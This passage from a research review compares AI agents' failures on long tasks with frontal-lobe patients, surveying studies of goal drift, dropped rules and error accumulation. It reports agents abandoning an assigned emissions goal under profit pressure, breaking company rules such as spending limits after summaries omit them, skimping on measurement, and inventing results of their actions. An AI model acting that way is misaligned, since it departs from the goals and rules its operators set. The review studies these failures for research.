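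The main score measures drift by comparing two runs. If the agent puts 80% of its available money into the right shares when nobody is pressuring it and 60% when somebody is, its drift is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. Zero means no drift, and 1 is the maximum.

All four models in the study (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku) drifted when the instructions simply stated the goal. Scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was low emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 when it was profit. Telling the agent that this was its "one and only goal" almost eliminated the drift. Weak instructions therefore explain much of the drift in this part of the experiment, so not all of it was a failure to keep a goal in mind.

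A second experiment comes much closer to a delayed intention. The agent was told to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size, and then to go back to cutting emissions. It got no signal when the fund reached that size, so it had to check the fund's value and recognise that it was time to change, much as a person doing the Hotel Test has to turn the clock round to see the time.

Here, even with the strong instructions, GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profit, and the other models did worse the longer that phase lasted. The exception was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which in 240 runs never put more new money into the wrong shares than it did in its comparison runs. Even after 64 steps, it only sometimes failed to sell a few of those it already held.

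The agents were generally worse at selling the old shares than at choosing new ones, although their instructions were to do both. After the switch, Claude 3.5 Haiku, for instance, bought almost only the right shares but kept more and more of the wrong ones. This resembles the behavior of a patient who leaves an errand undone without breaking a rule.

Arike and colleagues also had each agent state its goal at the end. Models that drifted more were more likely to name the wrong goal or mix it with the original one. This counts against the comparison with patients, because Shallice and Burgess's patients remembered what they were supposed to do, whereas GPT-4o mini failed to state its original goal correctly in most of its runs under the hardest conditions.

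*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the investment task with five newer models: GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B. It also included GPT-4o mini for comparison. Over 30 steps of pressure, GPT-4o mini drifted, while the newer models showed zero or almost zero drift.

GPT-4o mini was then allowed to drift for 30 steps, and newer models each had to continue from its record. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly continued in the wrong direction. The versions of Gemini and Claude that reason before acting usually identified the right goal but had trouble getting the fund back to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably recovered.

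It is hard to say how much of this is a failure of control, because a new employee who inherited 30 steps of consistent decisions might also reasonably conclude that the boss approved of them. The result also depends on the setting. The inherited record had a quite different effect in an emergency-room version of the task, in which the agent puts patients in order. The wording of the instructions mattered here too, as GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when they explicitly stated that existing investments counted as well as new money.

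The result that best matches the patients came from agents that had done the whole task themselves. They had to pursue low emissions for 32 steps and then return to profit. The newer models all recognised the change, which GPT-4o mini did not. Most of them then did fairly well, but Qwen3-235B and both versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept drifting while aware of the correct goal. When models instead took over a long record of this kind from GPT-4o mini, several could state the goal but acted on only part of it, putting all their new money into the right shares without selling the old ones.

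These results are imprecise, because each condition had ten runs and runs of the same model varied a lot. They do suggest that the failure has changed, since GPT-4o mini tended to lose the goal, while some of its successors keep it but don't carry it through.

Keeping to many small rules may be harder than keeping to one large goal. Surge AI publishes a test in which agents do long office tasks while following a company's written policies, much as people doing the errands must follow a sheet of rules. The best score is 52.3%, from Claude Opus 5.5, and Claude Fable 5.1 gets 47.1%. So models from the second half of 2026 still fail about half the time when they must follow rules over a long task. But the scores don't measure whether the models would follow the same policies in a short exchange, so they are evidence for only the long-task half of the pattern.

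### Measuring the parts and predicting the whole

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) measured how well a model does each part of a task by itself, calculated from this how well it should do the whole task, and checked whether it fell short. This is the nearest thing in the research on agents to the studies of patients, and it is stricter in how it treats weak parts. Smith and colleagues argued that patients may fail the Hotel Test because they do one part of it badly. Everitt's calculation already allows for such weaknesses, so a shortfall must have another cause.

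The tasks use three to five simulated toy blocks, each 5 to 10 centimetres high. In the simplest, the agent must build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each measurement is typically off by about a tenth of the block's height. For an 8-centimetre block, a single reading is typically off by about 0.8 centimetres, and the average of nine readings by about 0.27. The agent is told in its instructions that repeated measurements help.

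The method works as follows:

1. The model gets a single block and has to estimate its height. The researchers do this many times and record its errors.
2. A computer then simulates 10,000 towers. In each, it adds errors like the model's own to the true heights and picks the two blocks that seem tallest. The average result is what the model should achieve if it measures as carefully as it did in step 1.
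3. The model does the whole task, and the researchers compare its towers with the prediction and with towers of two random blocks.

The score is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the model achieves:

goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (predicted − random)

If random towers average 15 centimetres, the prediction is 17 and the model's towers average 16.5, the score is (16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.75. A model that measures poorly can still score 1, because the prediction accounts for its poor measuring.

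Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025. Most fell short of 1 on the tower task and on a longer one that combined measuring, planning and building. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest and may have reached 1. Models fell short mainly because they all took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each of five blocks once, noted that it should probably measure them several times, and went ahead without doing so.

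This is a clear case of a model having an ability but not using it when the task gets bigger. The researchers found that the growing length of the text didn't explain this. But in another task, the agent had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height and then build them, while one action in five went wrong at random and irrelevant Wikipedia passages appeared. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as well as their separate skills predicted. GPT-4o built towers almost perfectly when that was the only job, but lost this advantage in the larger task.

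Everitt and colleagues describe the shortfall as a lack of motivation, an explanation that is also hard to rule out in patients. When they told Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it", roughly the equivalent of paying people by the point, it did better, but still not as well as predicted. A likely alternative is that companies train models to give short answers and finish promptly, which would make a model stop measuring early even if it had no trouble organising the work.

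The results have other limits. No people did the tasks, so we don't know that a score of 0.75 is abnormal. Healthy people often miss part of the Six Elements test, and they might well skimp on measuring blocks too. The researchers dropped runs that went on too long, typically past about 100 steps, which excludes the sort of failure that ruined the vending machine runs. They also left out models that reason at length before acting, because these kept inventing the results of their own actions.

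The tasks are also short, and a gap between performance on the parts and on the whole appeared with five blocks and a few dozen actions. The gap can therefore arise without a long episode, and failures in long episodes may have a different cause.

### Long projects that succeeded

Some of this year's results in mathematics are strong evidence that current agents do not generally lose their way in long work. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026) reports that dozens of agents wrote it in 11 days under a single researcher. In October, Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, which takes up about 15,000 pages in the human literature. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026) reports that dozens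 of agents produced it in 24 days under the direction of the company's staff, and exposed errors in the published arguments.

Both projects started from proofs that people had already found, but the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a problem about quantum computers, had been open for years. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, November 2026) reports that a research system from the startup Physical Superintelligence found a proof on the third day of a run.

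These projects are far longer and harder than the errands, and the results are correct. A proof checker is a program that accepts a step only if it follows from what came before, so an agent can't pass by claiming that an unfinished proof is complete. This is an enormous change from the vending machine runs of early 2025, about a year and a half earlier, and it shows that some language model agents can sustain long work.

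It is less clear how much of the organising the agents did. A team can cut a long project into short pieces, so dozens of agents could have worked for 11 days without any single task lasting that long. An agent that lost track of what it was doing could hand over to a fresh one, and the finished proof wouldn't show it. But somebody has to divide the work, monitor the pieces and notice what is missing, which Penfield's sister couldn't do when making a supper. One researcher can hardly have done all of that for dozens of agents, so the agents presumably did much of it themselves. If so, the Fermat proof is direct evidence against the second half of the pattern, at least for work of this kind.

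This work is unusual in that the agent soon gets feedback from the checker on whether a step is right, much as a patient does from the examiner in card sorting. A person doing the errands gets no such feedback, and neither did the agent that wrote to the FBI. Agents may therefore do very well on long projects in mathematics and still drift in long projects without such feedback.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a similar division, a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones, though they expect its abilities in general to keep improving quickly. Companies can train a model by trial and error on tasks that a computer can mark, which would help to explain such a gap.

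But "open-ended" means something different here than in the patient studies. Kapoor and his co-authors contrast it with work whose quality is easy to verify, while Shallice and Burgess meant that the person decides what to do and when. The Six Elements test and the vending machine business both have exact scores, so their results are easy to verify, but the person or agent still has to decide when to move on. Agents trained on thousands of simulated vending machines might become very good at running them without improving at a new task in which they must decide the timing themselves.

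## Why do agents fail late in a task?

An agent can fail a long task without losing track of its goal, because a longer task gives it more chances to make a mistake. Suppose it gets each step right with probability p, one wrong step ruins the task, and p never changes. It then completes n steps with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, it finishes a 10-step task 90% of the time and a 100-step task 37% of the time. Its hundredth step is as reliable as its first, so a lower success rate on longer tasks doesn't by itself show that an agent becomes less reliable as it works.

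Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) rearrange the formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to find the longest task an agent can complete at a given success rate s, which is ln(s) / ln(p) steps.

| Accuracy per step | Steps the agent can complete half the time |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |

Raising an agent's success rate per step from 99% to 99.9% would hardly show on a short test, but it lets the agent manage tasks ten times as long. This may partly explain how agents went from ruining vending machine businesses to finishing enormous proofs in about a year and a half. An agent with a constant error rate can also fail late, so a late failure alone isn't evidence of drift. To show drift, we need to know whether agents become more likely to fail at each step as a task goes on.

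### Time horizons and half-lives

The best-known measurements of agents on long tasks come from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives each model a 50% time horizon, the length of task at which it is predicted to succeed half the time. METR measures a task's length by how long a human expert needs to do it, and agents are usually several times faster. To estimate the horizon, METR runs each agent six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fits a curve of success against human time.

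These tasks are now too easy to measure the best agents well. METR's *February 2026 progress report* described even an expanded set as nearly saturated. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that any time-horizon estimate above 16 hours was unreliable. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, an analysis of the updated data, estimates that horizons are growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024.

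As a simple explanation of the earlier results, the philosopher Toby Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a task would take a human. The agent would then have a half-life equal to its 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task would square the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task would have a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

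This is the pⁿ formula with minutes in place of steps. It predicts that the horizon for 80% success should be ln(0.8) / ln(0.5), or about 0.32, times the horizon for 50% success. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, the horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered that close enough to the prediction, given the noise.

A failure rate that changed during a task would produce a different curve. Statisticians often describe the change with a number k. If h is the 50% horizon, the success rate on a task of length t is 0.5 raised to the power (t/h)ᵏ. When k is 1 the failure rate is constant, when k is below 1 it falls as the task goes on, and when k is above 1 it rises. For an agent with a horizon of one hour, the curves would look like this:

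| Task length | Constant rate (k = 1) | Falling rate (k = 0.6) | Rising rate (k = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 84% | 74% | 92% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 35% | 14% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% | 0.4% |

If agents gradually lose track of the task, they should fail at a rising rate, as in the last column. Their results look like the column before it. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) reports that Gus Hamilton fitted such curves to METR's data and found k below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. Ord therefore dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate. Taken at face value, the fits mean that an agent is less likely to fail in its fourth hour than in its first.

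### A curve that several explanations fit

But the fits don't necessarily show that an agent becomes less likely to fail as a task goes on. Suppose that half of all tasks suit an agent, which has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of those tasks and a 10% chance for the rest. It will complete 50% of one-hour tasks, 41% of two-hour tasks (81% of one kind and 1% of the other) and 36.5% of three-hour tasks. With a single constant failure rate, completion would drop much faster, from 50% to 25% to 12.5%. The failure rate therefore seems to fall with time, but only because the results average two kinds of task, each with a constant rate.

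Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote, and METR's data suggest that it matters. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the problem is general. The k read off such a curve is only a lower limit on the k within tasks. A k of 0.6 from the curve is therefore compatible with a failure rate that falls, stays the same or rises within a task.

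Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether the failure rate rises as a run goes on. If the rate is constant, the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed should equal the success rate on two-hour tasks. If the rate rises, that chance should be higher.

When Zhao applied this idea to METR's data, none of the main analyses gave clear evidence of a falling rate. The strength of the evidence for a rising rate depended on which tasks were included. In the basic analysis, nine of the ten models in the newer data with horizons of at least 100 minutes showed a rising rate. None of the ten clearly did when Zhao kept only the tasks whose length METR had measured by timing people, rather than estimated. In that analysis, the median estimate for all 20 models in the newer data still pointed to a rising rate, but less strongly.

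Even the nine results don't establish that agents deteriorate. That conclusion assumes that the first hour of a two-hour task is no harder than a whole one-hour task. It may be harder, because a longer programming task may also involve more code to read from the start. METR's data record only whether the agent finished, so they can't show whether it was already going wrong early on.

### The same steps in a longer task

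Zhao tested that assumption on a task where every step has a checkable answer. The model starts with a small number, multiplies it by one number from a list, adds one from another list, and repeats. Starting from 2, "times 3, plus 1" gives 7. A 48-step chain began with the same 24 steps as a shorter chain. Qwen3-8B, a small open model that reasons before it answers, worked through 100 chains of each length eight times.

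The model made more mistakes on the same steps when more steps followed. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the chain continued to step 48. In a later experiment with different settings, among runs that were correct through step 18, the model failed somewhere in steps 19 to 24 in 1.8% of runs when the chain ended at step 24 and in 13.4% when it continued. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, got the first 48 steps right 31.5 percentage points less often when the chain continued to step 96.

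The pⁿ calculation therefore fails here if p comes from a short task, because the same steps are less reliable in a longer one. Most of Qwen's loss of reliability came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, which were there from the start and added only 144 tokens, so tiredness is a poor description of the cause. Asking for more steps alone made little difference. For gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists accounted for about half of the loss, and asking for more steps accounted for roughly another third.

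Qwen also made errors at a higher rate later in the run. In the first experiment, the share of 48-step chains it completed without an error was about 50 percentage points lower than it would have been if the error rate had stayed the same in the second half. When Zhao gave the model the correct value at step 24 and set the remaining steps as a new task, its error rate fell back to that of a short chain. This restart removed both the long lists and the model's earlier reasoning, so we can't tell which caused the extra errors.

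The experiment tested two fairly small models doing arithmetic in a single reply, without tools. It shows that what surrounds a step can make it harder, but not how much this affects a current agent working on a real project.

### Copying earlier mistakes

A model's own earlier errors could be part of the context for a step. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs no planning. The model gets a dictionary of common words, each with an assigned number. On each turn it receives one word, looks up its number, and adds it to a running total.

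All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But Qwen3-32B, the best of the models that answered without reasoning first, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that would have taken 69 turns. Accuracy per turn fell even when the researchers scored each turn against the model's previous total, so that one wrong total did not make all the later ones wrong.

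To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the answers were wrong, then measured the model's accuracy on turn 100. Even with a completely correct record, accuracy was somewhat lower than at the start, so length alone had some effect. The more errors the record contained, the lower accuracy fell, which they call self-conditioning. Their explanation is that a model learns in training to produce a likely continuation of the text before it, and after a series of wrong sums, another wrong sum is a likely continuation.

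Larger models were no less prone to self-conditioning, but models that reasoned before answering did not show it. Reasoning models could also complete far more steps in a single reply. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps without reasoning, while its reasoning counterpart R1 managed over 100, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. (An agent that completes 2,100 steps half the time must get about 99.97% of them right.) Most current agents reason before they act, so this simple kind of self-conditioning probably explains few of their failures.

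Earlier errors may still mislead a model when they are harder to recognise. A model that reasons can redo a sum and see that the total is wrong. But in the investment experiment by Menon and colleagues, some newer models went along with a long record of another model's bad purchases, which looked like a consistent policy rather than a mistake.

### Rules that fade and rules that vanish

An instruction given at the start of a run may also lose its effect as more text follows it. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) cites a study by Gamage in which models followed prohibitions less as a conversation went on but kept following instructions to do something. Gamage attributes this to models spreading their attention over more text.

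Chen examined a more drastic way for an agent to lose a rule. Long runs produce more text than a model can take in at once, so the scaffold (the software around the model) regularly replaces the older text with a short summary. The summary is meant to let the agent continue its work, and it can easily leave out a standing rule that hasn't come up for a while, such as "never email anyone outside the company".

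In Chen's test, the agent received a rule, did a long stretch of harmless work, and then got a request that it could fulfill only by breaking the rule. Seven models from seven companies went through nine such scenarios.

| What the agent had in front of it | Runs in which it broke the rule |
|---|---|
| The full history, including the rule | 0% |
| A summary of the history | 30% |
| A summary, with the rule added back word for word | 0% |
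| No rule at any point | 47% |

A language model judged whether the rule was still present in each summary. Agents never broke the rule when it was present, but broke it 38% of the time when it was missing. These figures include runs in which outside text interfered with the summary. Missing rules did not always lead to violations because many models refuse some of the requests anyway. Violations rose by 50 percentage points for company rules, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 for general safety norms that models learn in training, such as not revealing someone's social security number.

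Chen also had one model write the summary and another act on it. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 7% of runs when working from its own summaries and in 53% when working from DeepSeek's. So a model may look careful because its summaries are good, and might look careless in a different scaffold. Violations also rose with repeated summarising, reaching 78% after four rounds.

Restoring one sentence removed the problem, which is strong evidence that losing it was a cause. But the agents in these runs no longer had the rule, unlike a patient who can recite the rules and still breaks them. The evidence that models ignore a rule they still have is weaker. GLM-5.1 never broke a rule that was still in its unsummarised history of 5,900 tokens. That is a short history for an agent, so the rule's influence could still fade over a much longer run.

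As Chen tightened the limit on summaries from 300 words to 15, the share that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%. A scaffold that writes longer summaries, or that always keeps the first message, would lose fewer rules.

### When a longer task is a different task

All of these accounts treat a long task as a short one with more steps. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) test this in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* with a benchmark called HORIZON, which lengthens tasks in two ways. One inserts steps that the agent can't skip, such as checking a file's permissions before changing it. The other joins several separate tasks into one, so it more closely resembles the Six Elements test.

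Researchers ran GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet on websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated pair of robot arms, and collected more than 3,100 runs. Success held up for a while and then dropped sharply, very early for websites and later for operating systems and databases. Part of the first drop may be an artefact, because the researchers started from web and operating-system tasks that GPT-5-mini had already solved, perhaps some of them by luck.

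The robot arms had the steepest decline. Their world consisted of three coloured cubes.

| Length of task | GPT-5-mini | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 93% | 96% |
| Second | 41% | 26% |
| Third | 26% | 11% |
| Longest | 7% | 4% |

Errors accumulating at a constant rate could not produce this drop in success. If GPT-5-mini succeeds at the shortest task 93% of the time, it should succeed at a task ten times as long 46% of the time. For success to fall to 7%, the longest task would have to be about 34 times as long as the shortest.

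Drift can't explain it either. In this part of the study, the model wrote its whole plan before the simulator carried it out, so it could not drift during the run. In one failed plan, the model had an arm pick up a cube, then sent the same arm to pick up a second cube without putting down the first. This problem never arises in a task with one cube. Combining easy tasks added a new requirement, to keep track of how one part affects the next, and the models did this badly from the first line of the plan.

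Wang and colleagues also had a language model label the cause of each failure. Its labels agreed well with a human expert's on 40 runs.

| Main cause of failure | GPT-5-mini | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Bad planning or a wrong action | 64.9% | 46.5% |
| Earlier information no longer available | 18.3% | 2.2% |
| Trouble with, or misreading of, the environment | not stated | 32.5% |
| Misunderstood instruction | not stated | 16.5% |

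They conclude that poor planning and memory become the main causes of failure as tasks get longer. The published shares of failures by cause don't show this, because they pool tasks of all lengths. Poor planning may well have been the main cause of failure on short tasks too.

The text also names forgetting, in the sense of ignoring a constraint that is still in view, as a main bottleneck. But in the same breakdown, forgetting and false assumptions together account for at most 2.5% of GPT-5-mini's failures and 4.4% of Claude's. The exact figures deserve little weight, because another chart in the paper gives totals that are hard to reconcile with these, and one chart names older models than the text does. Only 0.1% of failures were labelled as a build-up of earlier errors, all of them in operating-system tasks. That fits with self-conditioning being rare in models that reason, though a judge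 who looks for the immediate cause of a failure could easily miss a slow build-up behind it.

### What reminders, plans and checks do

Reminders have the clearest quantitative evidence. In Chen's test, restoring the rule after each summary added about 47 tokens and cut violations from 30% to zero. It did not make the agents overcautious, since they completed 99% of a set of permitted requests, compared with 90% when the rule was left somewhere in the full history. Keeping the rule in the system message, a block of instructions that many scaffolds never summarise, worked equally well. The reminder's content seems to matter, since the vending machine agents received repeated prompts to continue their mission and stayed off course.

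The most dramatic result on written plans comes from *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (Arjmandi, 2026). It tests a system in which the language model only makes proposals, and ordinary code keeps the record of goals, evidence and commitments. Arjmandi ran the system with and without its stored plan on a game from ARC-AGI-3, a test for AI agents. Removing the plan raised the abandonment score from 0, meaning the agent never abandoned its plan, to 1, the maximum. Removing a different part, which links goals to objects in the game, changed nothing.

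The evidence is slight because it comes from one game with three runs per condition, and the score could not be calculated for one of the three runs without the plan. The agent completed no levels in any of the project's 52 runs, so sticking to the plan had no visible benefit.

A bigger problem is how abandonment was measured. When Arjmandi removed the stored plan, the software still computed a plan but did not show it to the model. A move counted as abandonment if it matched neither the planned action nor the planned target. A score of 1 therefore means that the model's moves never matched a plan it could not see, which might be true of almost any agent, even one that had abandoned nothing. A fairer test would be to let the model write its own plan, remove that plan, and measure how soon the model's moves depart from it.

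Agents can also make mistakes in carrying out a plan they have been given. Sinha and colleagues told their models exactly what to do on every turn, and the models still went wrong within a few turns. Reasoning before each answer helped them much more.

The scaffold as a whole can make a large difference to how long a task an agent can complete. *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of more than 1,500 papers by Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), reports that studies have repeatedly found that the same model completes longer tasks in a better scaffold. METR chooses a scaffold for each model after trying it on practice tasks, so the time horizons it reports apply to the model and scaffold together.

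Outside checks reduce the number of errors that build up over a task. If a check catches a share c of an agent's mistakes and the agent corrects them at once, the error rate per step falls from 1 − p to (1 − p)(1 − c). For example, an agent that gets 99% of steps right, with a check that catches 90% of its errors, makes an average of one lasting error per 1,000 steps. It will finish a 100-step task 90% of the time instead of 37%. A proof checker catches almost every invalid step, which helps explain how agents could work through thousands of pages of mathematics.

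However, the check has to bring in outside information. According to the same survey, models do not reliably improve their reasoning by reviewing it without such information. Zhao's fresh start at step 24 worked because the model received a value known to be correct. If it had restarted from its own answer, it would have carried any earlier mistake into the second half.

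## How well do the patients serve as a model for agents?

Nobody appears to have applied the concept of strategy application disorder to language model agents, or to have given agents the Six Elements or Multiple Errands test. But researchers have compared language models with other neurological patients, and in 2026 one group compared them directly with frontal patients.

### Dementia, aphasia and split brains

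Some early comparisons between patients and language models were about terminology. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, used the false statements of language models to show how changing the metaphor can change the way people understand a machine. Confabulation, in which a patient fills a gap in memory with something untrue and believes it, may describe these statements better than the usual term, hallucination.

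Vazquez (2023), in *Artificial Neuropsychology*, gave three versions of ChatGPT the Tower of Hanoi, a clinical planning test in which a player moves disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. All three got the top score of 1 for an efficient solution. Vazquez then disguised the puzzle as a job for a crane operator moving filter platforms between holes, and changed the stacking rule. GPT-4's score fell to 0.61, while five programmers averaged 0.94. After a hint that this was not the Tower of Hanoi, GPT-4 scored 0 and the programmers 0.95. The models had very likely read solutions to the original puzzle in training, so a well-known clinical test can overstate how well a model plans.

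BMJ Group's *Almost all leading AI chatbots show signs of cognitive decline* reports that most chatbots did badly enough on dementia screening tests to suggest mild cognitive impairment, and that older versions tended to do worse, like older patients. The comparison, a joke from the journal's Christmas issue, is flawed because an old chatbot hasn't declined, but was built before its developers knew how to build a better one.

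Aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage, has attracted more technical work. In *Comparison of Large Language Model with Aphasia*, Watanabe, Inoue and colleagues (2025) used brain scans of people at rest to estimate how long each person's brain activity stays in one stable state and how often it moves to another. People with receptive aphasia, who may speak fluently but understand poorly, had a different pattern from people whose main trouble is producing speech. Four fairly small language models resembled the people with receptive aphasia. Watanabe and colleagues warn that the causes may differ, since a model's false statements may come from bad training data and a patient's from a stroke. Only six of their patients had Wernicke's aphasia, the type closest to the models.

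A stricter approach is to damage a model on purpose. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) set some of the numbers inside five small models to zero and examined 112,426 of their outputs. They found every symptom of aphasia they looked for, but mostly in different proportions from those in patients. A model can therefore show the same symptom as a patient without having the same syndrome, which is a good reason to compare agents and frontal patients on several features at once.

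Two comparisons come closer to the frontal patients, because they concern knowing what to do and not doing it. *Comprehension Without Competence* (Zhang, 2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 said 9.11 was larger than 9.9 but could correctly explain how to compare decimals. Zhang calls this "computational split-brain syndrome", after a condition in which two parts of the brain cannot coordinate. Zhang proposes that it happens because training treats descriptions of a method and worked examples of it alike, as text to predict, and the model ends up with separate internal pathways for explaining the method and for carrying it out.

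This sounds like EVR, who could reason about other people's problems but not manage his own. But comparing two decimals takes a single step, so a model that gets it wrong has failed a short test. Zhang also limits the analysis to models without tools or scaffolds, which leaves out agents. Zhang predicts that the problem will persist as models grow. The long computer-checked proofs of 2026 show that the problem needn't stop an agent from finishing very exact work, but they don't refute the prediction, because a proof checker is the kind of outside help Zhang allows for.

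The position paper *Beyond Scaling* (Tian, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compares the two directly. It says that patients with focal prefrontal damage keep their language and knowledge but fail at planning and at carrying out goals with many steps. Tian, Cai and colleagues think today's leading models are in the same state, because they know a lot but tend to fail over a long series of actions. They propose adding a separate executive layer to the scaffold to split up goals, manage memory and notice drift, and they want it to run on the user's own phone or computer.

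Tian and colleagues offer no data on patients or agents for this analogy, and it simplifies the patients. In the Greenwich study, people whose damage led them to break rules could still plan. The patients in Iowa attempted more than half of the desk tasks, so they did not fail completely. People who did badly on the Hotel Test had damage in many places, which gives little support to the idea of a single executive part that engineers could copy. An agent may well benefit from a better scaffold, but the evidence for that comes from experiments on scaffolds. Studies of brain damage can't help decide where the software should run, which depends on delays and access to data.

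### Five conditions

A useful comparison has to cover more than one resemblance. The table sets out five features of the human pattern.

| Feature of the patients | Do agents show it? |
|---|---|
| Normal scores on short executive tests | Mostly not in models from 2024 and 2025, with exceptions; unclear for the newest |
| Rules still known at the end | Yes in some newer models, no in some older ones |
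| Failure tied to self-started switching, not to length alone | Open: the nearest experiments didn't test it |
| Too long on one task, with rule breaks | Partly; some agents stop too early instead |
| Improvement from reminders without content | Open: the reminders that worked had content |

In short tests by de Langis and colleagues, six open models had excellent memories but could barely sort cards, and Dolan describes larger models that failed a long Stroop list. But *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility* (2025) reports that models able to take in images can match people at card sorting, so results depend on the model and on how researchers present the cards. The same paper describes models that made patient-like errors when told to play someone with prefrontal damage. This is weak evidence of a shared fault, because a model that has read about patients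 can imitate one.

GPT-4o mini often could not state its original goal after managing the investment fund, so it is a poor match for the patients in this respect. Several newer models are a much better match because they could state the goal but still left old investments unsold.

**Switching or length.** If agents have the same trouble as the patients, they should fail even a short run when they have to switch tasks without a cue, but manage a much longer run when something tells them to switch.

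*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) comes nearest to testing this. An agent handles 90 scheduling requests in a row and has three groups of tools that do the same job. Only one group is reliable at a time. Without warning, the reliable group changes after turn 15 and may change again after turns 40 and 65. At the two later points, Ye split the run into three branches, one where an earlier group became reliable again, one where another group did, and one where nothing changed. Comparing the branches separates the effect of a change from the effect of time.

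Time made little difference. When two branches reached the same reliable group by different routes, the agents' final shares of calls to that group differed by at most 0.06. The latest change mattered more. A change away from the current group lowered DeepSeek-V4-Pro's accuracy score by about 0.40 compared with no change.

An agent can complete every request and still get a low accuracy score. Ye takes the share of calls that went to the right group after each change and multiplies these shares together, so an agent that sends half its calls there after each of two changes scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. GPT-5.5 averaged only 0.14, but it completed between 69% and 100% of requests, depending on the branch. It kept calling the other groups as well as the right one, which is wasteful but doesn't much resemble a patient stuck on the sums.

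These results suggest that a change of circumstances can cause an agent more difficulty than 90 turns of work. They don't show that agents struggle to switch without a cue, because a failed call is itself a cue that something has changed. Length did matter in the investment experiment, where nothing signalled the switch and most of the agents did worse the longer the first phase lasted. We can't tell how much the missing signal mattered, because there was no version in which the switch was announced.

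A patient who spends six minutes on the first set of sums stays too long on one part of the task, and some agents make a similar mistake. DeepSeek-V4-Pro tended to settle on one group of tools early in Ye's test and keep using it whether or not it worked. Some vending machine agents also fixed on one matter and neglected the rest of the business. But the models that had to measure toy blocks gave up too soon, taking fewer measurements than they needed. Agents that stop early and agents that never move on may both be bad at deciding when to stop, but a single average would hide both errors.

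The tones in the Hotel Test were reminders that told patients nothing about what to do next. Chen's agents improved when given a reminder that repeated the missing rule word for word. Ye told agents to reuse the tool that last worked and to change groups after a failure. With that instruction, GPT-5.5's accuracy score rose from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 0.38 to 0.74. The two weaker models barely improved, from 0.13 to 0.15 and from 0.25 to 0.32. The stronger models could evidently follow the right policy and had not adopted it by themselves, but the instruction may have taught them the policy rather than reminded them of it. The closest thing to a tone in these experiments is the vending machine program's prompt to continue the mission, and it didn't get stalled agents going again.

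The patients may not all meet the five conditions either. One of the three patients from 1991 failed short frontal tests. The evidence on tones comes from ten other people, and Manly's group did not choose them for passing standard tests. Because the human pattern is partly combined from several studies, an agent that shows only three or four of its features may differ from the patients no more than some patients differ from one another.

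### An earlier self and a deleted rule

Doctors can compare a patient with the person he was before the brain damage. EVR's earlier career shows that he could once handle long, open-ended tasks, and his scans show the damage. An ordinary agent has no comparable history or scans. If it can't divide its time among six jobs, it may have never learned how rather than lost the ability.

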